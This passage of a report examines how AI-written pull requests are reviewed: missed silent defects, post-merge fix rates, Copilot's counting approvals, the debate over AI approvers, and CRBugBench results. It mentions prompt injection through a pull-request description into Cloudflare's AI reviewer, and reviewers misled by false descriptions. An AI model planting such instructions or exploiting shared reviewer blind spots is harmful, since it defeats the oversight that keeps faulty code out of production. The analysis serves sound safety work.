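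The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the checks, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement. One of these functions had to total a member's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

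Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects (61%) unfixed in the solutions they handed in. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was barely higher on the defects they had fixed, so a team would learn very little from asking reviewers how sure they are.

Few participants had simply relied on the compulsory checks. The table shows how far they got.

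| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed another two defects by less targeted means, for a total of 28. General checking accounted for the most missed defects. In 23 tasks, participants did things like rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its own code, without deciding what might be wrong. In five tasks, they saw output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

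Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though practice may explain some of the increase. A visible failure may also have made people briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 defects involved only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

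The 61% isn't a miss rate for pull-request review, because the functions were short, most participants were intermediate programmers, and fix rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%. A reviewer who knows the project might do better. But two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, and a reviewer who has just read twenty sound changes in a row may well be less alert than these participants.

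Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 pull requests contain a silent fault, and that a reviewer catches four of them, which is close to the rate in the experiment. The reviewer approves the other 96, six of which are faulty. Review has lowered the share of faulty changes from 10% to about 6%, which is useful but a much smaller improvement than most people would assume from the word "approved".

### Merged changes that needed a fix

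Outside the laboratory, a later repair is one sign that review missed a fault. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs to merged pull requests in AIDev's more popular repositories. They counted a second pull request as a repair if it merged within 30 days, changed at least one of the same files and directly fixed a problem the first had introduced. For most pairs, a language model judged whether the second was a direct fix. A researcher rechecked 60 pairs that the model had called direct fixes and confirmed 54 of them.

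| Merged pull requests | Number | Followed by a verified fix |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' | 2,012 | 74 (3.68%) |
| Humans' | 4,063 | 95 (2.34%) |

Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the true odds could be only slightly higher or more than double. The difference came to between one and two extra fixes per 100 merges.

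Both rates are probably too low. They leave out repairs that took longer than 30 days or touched other files, and faults that nobody noticed. Some pull requests in the human group may also contain unmarked agent work. The merges date from the first half of 2025, so the agents were much weaker than today's.

The study can't show how many faults review prevented. Across all repositories, agents' merges that later needed a fix had received slightly fewer review comments than the others. Within a single repository, the pattern reversed. A merge with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. Difficult changes probably attract more discussion and contain more faults. A long exchange before approval is therefore a reason to watch the change after the merge.

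The agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merged changes, and people opened 27.4%. A team may welcome agents fixing their own changes, but each fix is another pull request for someone to approve.

### What reviewers say about the work

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and 78% of them had reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI. After such pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

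Respondents didn't reject a change just because an AI had written it. They were willing to spend time on one if it was limited in scope and justified by reasons that fitted the project. They also wanted testing beyond the automated checks, a person who answered questions and someone to maintain the code after it merged. If these were missing, reviewers described postponing the change, passing it to someone else or examining it more like an auditor than a colleague. Rahman and colleagues call the missing work "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to do what the contributor left out.

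The request for testing beyond the automated checks fits the experiment well, since those checks don't find silent defects. But people who answer a survey about review may care more about it than most, and they may not follow their own rules when they're busy. At Bashi AI, one of the two engineers admitted approving changes without reading every line.

Reviewers seem to be writing fewer comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations and prominent developers working on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on the rest. Reviewers may be reading just as much but leaving small points to automated tools, or the pull requests may contain more lines that need no comment. Still, comments fell on both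 kinds of pull request, which suggests that the pressure on reviewers also affects reviews of people's code.

### Copilot's approval can now count

In September 2026, GitHub offered a way to relieve that pressure. Every Copilot code review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone doesn't affect merging. If an administrator turns on a further setting, Copilot can submit an approval, which GitHub counts towards the required number.

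The setting is in public preview and off by default. Enterprise administrators can keep it off everywhere or leave the choice to each organisation. An organisation can turn it on or off for all its repositories, enable it for some of them or let repository administrators decide. Within a repository, administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

Maria and Tom, who maintain the online shop in the earlier examples, could let Copilot approve changes only to the help pages. A correction to the returns policy could then merge once Copilot had approved it and the "test" check had passed. A change to the payment code would still need approval from Maria or Tom. If they also required a code owner's review and listed only people as owners, Copilot's approval presumably wouldn't count as that review. They would then have to leave the help pages without an owner for the new setting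 to save them time.

When someone pushes new commits, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval, and a developer can ask for a new review. GitHub says this works as it does for a human reviewer. A human's approval lapses only if the team has chosen to dismiss stale approvals, so a cautious team would turn that rule on as well. Dismissal prevents an old approval from covering new code, but it doesn't ensure that a person reviews that code, because the new approval can also come from Copilot.

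The setting has the greatest effect on Copilot's own work. When Maria asks the cloud agent for a change, GitHub doesn't count her approval, so that a second developer has to look at it. If the setting lets Copilot's approval count for those files, that approval could replace the second developer's. Maria would then mark the draft as ready and merge it, and she might be the only person who had seen it.

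### The dispute over who should approve

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Monperrus argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, faster and at a larger scale than people can. Agents already review routine changes in industry, such as package updates, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and new tests. Monperrus would keep human review for architectural decisions that will affect a project for years, for security-critical code in regulated systems, and for changes that an agent can't judge because it hasn't been given the requirements. For everything else, he finds mandatory human review hard to defend on technical grounds.

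The experiment gives this view some support. If people confidently hand in most silent defects, a rule requiring human approval is weaker than it sounds. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to a person isn't enough to make that person meaningfully responsible. Their remedy, unlike Monperrus's, is to give reviewers tools that show what the passing checks have left untested.

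Several companies reserve approval for people. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a product that sends a team of agents to look for bugs in each pull request, test one another's findings and rank them by severity. The product doesn't approve pull requests, and Anthropic describes approval as "still a human call". Anthropic's course, discussed earlier, goes further and recommends human code owners. According to *how we built a system for ai agents to ship real code*, AI review at the software-testing company mabl can block a pull request but can't approve one, and a person always makes the final decision.

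The argument for mabl's arrangement is that wrongly approving a change can do more harm than wrongly blocking one. When an AI reviewer wrongly blocks a change, the developer loses some time and can appeal to a colleague, but a wrongly approved fault goes into main, and nobody may look at it again. A team can therefore let a mediocre reviewer block changes, but shouldn't let it approve them until it is much better.

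Anthropic hasn't taken one consistent position. Its *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to organising software development around agents, describes layers of review by agents and reserves human review for regulated and critical code, which is close to what Monperrus proposes. Anthropic's Claude Approvals agent can also approve routine changes.

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, lets its AI reviewer both approve and block merge requests. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised agents that check areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, discards weak ones and makes the decision. It approves a merge request that has only minor suggestions, or even a single warning if there is no risk to production. It withdraws its approval if several warnings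 form a pattern, and blocks the merge if there is one critical finding. Cloudflare deliberately set these rules to favour approval.

A human reviewer can override the system by commenting "break glass", for instance to release an urgent repair. The author of a change can reply "won't fix" to a finding, and the system then treats it as resolved. Both are sensible ways to keep the system's mistakes from holding up work, but they depend on knowing who wrote the comment, which is difficult when an agent uses someone else's account.

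An AI reviewer also reads text that the author controls. Cloudflare found that a carefully written description could in theory insert instructions into the coordinator's prompt, and it now strips the markers that would make this possible. A successful trick would hide a warning if the reviewer only comments, but could meet one of the conditions for a merge if the reviewer's approval counts.

Cloudflare says the system isn't a replacement for human review, "at least not yet with today's models". The AI reviewers don't know why a system was designed the way it was, can't confirm that every program using a changed interface has been updated, and often miss bugs that depend on the timing of events. Monperrus would also leave some of these cases to people, so the two sides disagree more about ordinary changes than difficult ones.

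### How many bugs AI reviewers find

The best measurement so far comes from CRBugBench, a benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with hardly any human supervision. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 public repositories and 800 from one large company's private code. Each task contains a past pull request with a bug that somebody later confirmed and fixed.

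The reviewing agent receives the repository as it was at the time, the change, and the change's description. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any of the first five matches the known bug.

On the public repositories, the best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. The last figure is the best argument for using such a tool, because those bugs had already got past whatever review the project had.

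The benchmark can't show whether AI reviewers are better than people because, by design, people had found all the bugs in the first group before the merge and none of those in the second. It also measures only how many known bugs an agent finds, not false alarms, so a reviewer that raised five doubts about every change could score well. For an approval, the missed bugs matter most. An agent that approved every change in which it found nothing serious would have let through more than a quarter of these.

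Results on the company's private code were up to 25.5% lower. More of the bugs there could be confirmed only with knowledge of the wider project, and the models certainly hadn't seen the code in training. Agents also did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. The agents mostly read and searched, and even Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one turn in ten. If a team wants to count only some AI approvals, small changes in self-contained files are a good place to start.

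Older data is less favorable to automated reviewers. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared AIDev pull requests that had review comments but no formal decision. Of the 1,176 with comments only from people, 68.37% merged, compared with 45.20% of the 281 with comments only from automated reviewers. They also examined the 98 bot-reviewed pull requests that closed without merging, and counted a comment as useful "signal" if it contained keywords for problems such as crashes, security flaws or poor performance. In 60.2% of these pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments were signal.

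Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They didn't score the comments on merged pull requests, and those comments may have been just as noisy. Pull requests without human comments may also merge less often because nobody is interested in them. The keyword method would miss a plain remark such as "this ignores refunds", and the tools included security scanners as well as language models. The data is from 2025, and CRBugBench shows how much the models have improved since.

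Better AI comments don't necessarily lead to better decisions by the people who read them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned. A team that keeps human approval might therefore ask the reviewer to read the change before opening the AI's review.

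Vendors report better results, all from their own measurements. Anthropic says the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced Code Review, and that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it. But an engineer who ignores a wrong comment may not bother to mark it, so the 1% is probably too low. Neither percentage includes the bugs the tool missed.

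Cloudflare counted 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests between 10 March and 9 April 2026. The median review took under four minutes, and the average cost was $1.19. Engineers used the override 288 times, or on 0.6% of merge requests, the figure Cloudflare is proudest of. The override rate would be more informative as a share of the merge requests that the system had blocked, but Cloudflare doesn't give that number. The rate also doesn't measure wrong approvals, since nobody needs to override an approval. To measure those, Cloudflare would have to count how many approved changes later needed a repair, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did.

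### When the author and the reviewer are similar models

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an agent writes 100 faults and catches 70 of them when it checks its own work, leaving 30. If a reviewing agent also catches 70% of faults, and its misses are unrelated to the first agent's, nine would remain. If it misses exactly the same faults, all 30 would remain and its approval would add nothing. Two agents built on the same model, or trained on much the same code, could fall anywhere between these extremes.

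Chowdhury and colleagues mention this worry about reviewers and authors from the same provider but didn't test it. CRBugBench doesn't settle it either, because its pull requests go back to 2015, so people must have written many of them, and a model that finds people's bugs may still overlook its own. A direct test would have several models review their own and one another's faulty code, then compare how often each missed its own faults with how often it missed the others'.

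Anthropic's Claude Code Review examines nearly every pull request in the company. Willison (July 2026) reported in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that Claude Tag, which people use through Slack, landed 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests. Claude is therefore probably both author and reviewer of much of that team's code. Cloudflare's system uses models from more than one company, which might reduce the overlap between author and reviewer, although Cloudflare chose them for cost and ability.

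Different models can share an error if the pull request's description misleads both of them. In CRBugBench, some reviewers accepted false statements in pull-request descriptions and code comments. People can be misled too. When participants in the experiment asked the agent to check its own code, any blind spots in its check carried over into their decisions.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) found the clearest failures in things the human operator couldn't observe directly, such as backups, monitoring and automatic recovery. It argues that people who delegate supervision to an AI need to know what it actually observed and how much they can conclude from its output. An approval from Copilot could be good evidence that a help page has no broken links but poor evidence that last night's backup can be restored.

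Evidence from outside both models avoids much of this difficulty. One of Bashi AI's engineers found an unreliable change by running it five times, and that check worked regardless of who had written or approved the change.

### Testing after the merge

Some companies are moving part of the checking to a later stage. Anthropic says its merges per day grew more than tenfold, until source control became its biggest development bottleneck, and that it moved to its own version-control system in five months. The earlier statement that Anthropic is moving towards testing between merge and deployment is based on @IT's account.

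When tests run after the merge, developers don't wait in a queue while the system tests each change against the latest main. If a test fails, the team or a program reverts the change. exe.dev's *replace your ci* (2026) accepts that this can work for people but argues that it doesn't work for agents, at least as of June 2026. An agent is always new to the codebase, so it keeps breaking parts of the project it hasn't looked at, and it needs to run all the tests while it works. By the time a test fails after the merge, the agent session that understood the change has ended.

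A second agent might make up for the lost session. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude investigating failures in testing and deployment, and producing a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. The figure is Anthropic's own and doesn't measure how often the analysis is right.

On GitHub, a team that ran all its tests only after the merge would have to drop the required check. Main would sometimes contain broken code, and other agents would start new work from it. The team would then need another way to keep that code from customers, such as blocking deployment until the tests pass. The Karakun developer's site had no such safeguard when the deletions reached main.
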